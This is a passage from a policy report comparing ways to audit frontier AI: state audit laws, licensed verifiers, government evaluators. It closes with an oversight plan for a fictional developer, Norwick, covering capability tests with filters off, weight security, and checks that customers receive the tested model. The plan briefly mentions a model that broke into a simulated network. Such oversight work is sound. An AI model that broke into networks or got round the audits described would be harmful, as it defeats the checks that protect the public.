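| California | SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for verifiers |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering or conducting audits |
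| Virginia | HB 797 | Orders a study and recommendations on licensing |

The group favours these laws and advised on some of them. California plans to certify verifiers by 2028, according to Stan. An earlier version of SB 813, which California Assembly staff analysed, would have created a state commission to write the standards.

The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first requirement for third-party audits of large frontier developers. Norwick may be too small for the law to cover.

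Developers have mixed views. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the shared approach of the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for a national standard. That endorsement may not extend to audits, which only Illinois requires. *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), by the technology trade association NetChoice, objected that companies would face penalties of up to $3 million although frontier safety audits had no recognised standards, methods or certified auditors.

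NetChoice has a point about standards, and Brundage and colleagues largely agree with it but draw a different conclusion. A legal duty gives people a reason to write standards and train auditors, but if it applies before enough auditors are ready, companies may buy shallow audits.

The Illinois audits also share the main weakness of certification. They determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols, according to the law firm Akerman, so a developer with a weak protocol could comply fully. The law does more than ISO/IEC 42001 to expose weak protocols, because it requires developers to publish their safety frameworks.

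Licensing would not by itself make verifiers independent. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to the company's own risk teams and a right to publish their findings. Chiodo approves of access to people, since a million documents can overwhelm an auditor, but told Krywko that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with staff will find it hard to criticise them. Amodei would let Anthropic remove sensitive information from reports, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Critics doubt that anyone could distinguish the two, so a licence should let the verifier appeal to a regulator about deletions.

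### Government evaluators

Government evaluators don't depend on developers' fees, and they can use secret information about weapons and hackers. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 would probably need government involvement. But governments must compete with AI companies for staff, and political leaders can pressure their own evaluators.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order letting the federal government spend up to a month examining the national security risks of the most advanced AI systems before their release. Developers take part voluntarily, according to Newsday (2026). The process was confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president in September to publish the rules. It is reasonable to keep test questions secret, but outsiders cannot judge a review without knowing what it requires.

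The administration has also encouraged private audits. In late September, it agreed on voluntary safety commitments with leading AI companies, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Desai criticised the agreement for not defining who may assess a developer or what makes an assessor independent.

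SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic later set deadlines, agreeing to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract for a narrow audit that produces no report for years.

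Members of Congress have proposed compulsory federal evaluations, but none of their bills had become law by early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Main strength | Main cost | Support | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme built on ISO/IEC 42001 | Existing certifiers and international recognition | Slow to write, voluntary, and the client pays | The SCC, for higher-risk uses in general | An idea for frontier developers |
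| Licensed private verifiers | Specialist skills under public rules | Too few auditors and no agreed criteria; payment can still bias results | Transparency Coalition and state lawmakers | Illinois has required audits; California is preparing standards |
| Government evaluators | No client fees, and access to secret information | Competition for staff, political pressure and secrecy | The Trump administration, on a voluntary basis | Voluntary federal reviews; the UK institute already tests models |

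Certifiers are best suited to checking whether a company does what it says, specialist verifiers to finding out what a model can do, and governments to judging threats that depend on secret information. If one of these checks had to be compulsory, specialist verification would add the most, because it provides what ISO/IEC 42001 audits most lack.

### A combined plan for Norwick

Norwick trains one large model a year and releases smaller updates every few months. It could divide the work like this:

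| What to check | Who checks | How often | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system, with the whole-company scope | Ruth, Daniel and Mei | Every year, with a full audit every third year | Release records, every version of the risk limits, cloud invoices, and staff |
| Dangerous capabilities | An independent evaluation firm | Before staff or customers get wide access to a large model; shorter tests for updates | Several versions with filters off, plus tools and computing power |
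| Filters and access limits | A separate team from that firm | Before each major release, then every quarter | The full service as customers use it |
| Protection of the weights | Security testers | Every year and after major changes to the computers | Storage systems, staff accounts and access logs |
| Bias in the recruitment tool | A product certifier | For each major version of the model or the tool | Test results and realistic applications from both companies |
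| Whether customers have the tested model | Automated checks, which the evaluation firm samples | Continuously | The identity of each live version and its filter settings |
| Severe hacking or weapons risks | A government evaluator, if one agrees | When a model crosses Norwick's threshold | The unrestricted model, in a secure setting |
| Unresolved findings | Independent members of Norwick's board | Every quarter and before a disputed release | All reports in full |

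An AAL-1 audit of the yearly model would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Norwick could reasonably add the records of computing use and the check that customers have the tested model, both from AAL-2, without paying for the rest of that level. If Norwick couldn't afford all of this, it should start with its most capable unreleased model, because that model writes company code and a narrow certificate may not cover it.

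The board members should choose the evaluation firm and agree on a fixed fee for several years, so that the product team cannot replace a strict evaluator after one bad report. The firm should receive Norwick's pass marks before testing starts. Norwick should also give the firm written permission to send serious findings to the certifier, since confidentiality would otherwise prevent Ruth from learning about them.

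The evaluation firm would repeat the test, with more attempts, on the new model that had broken into the simulated network, while the security testers examined how well its weights were protected. Until both had finished and the safeguards were working, Norwick would restrict the model to the few employees who needed it for testing. On her next visit, Ruth would compare the access logs with the list of those employees.
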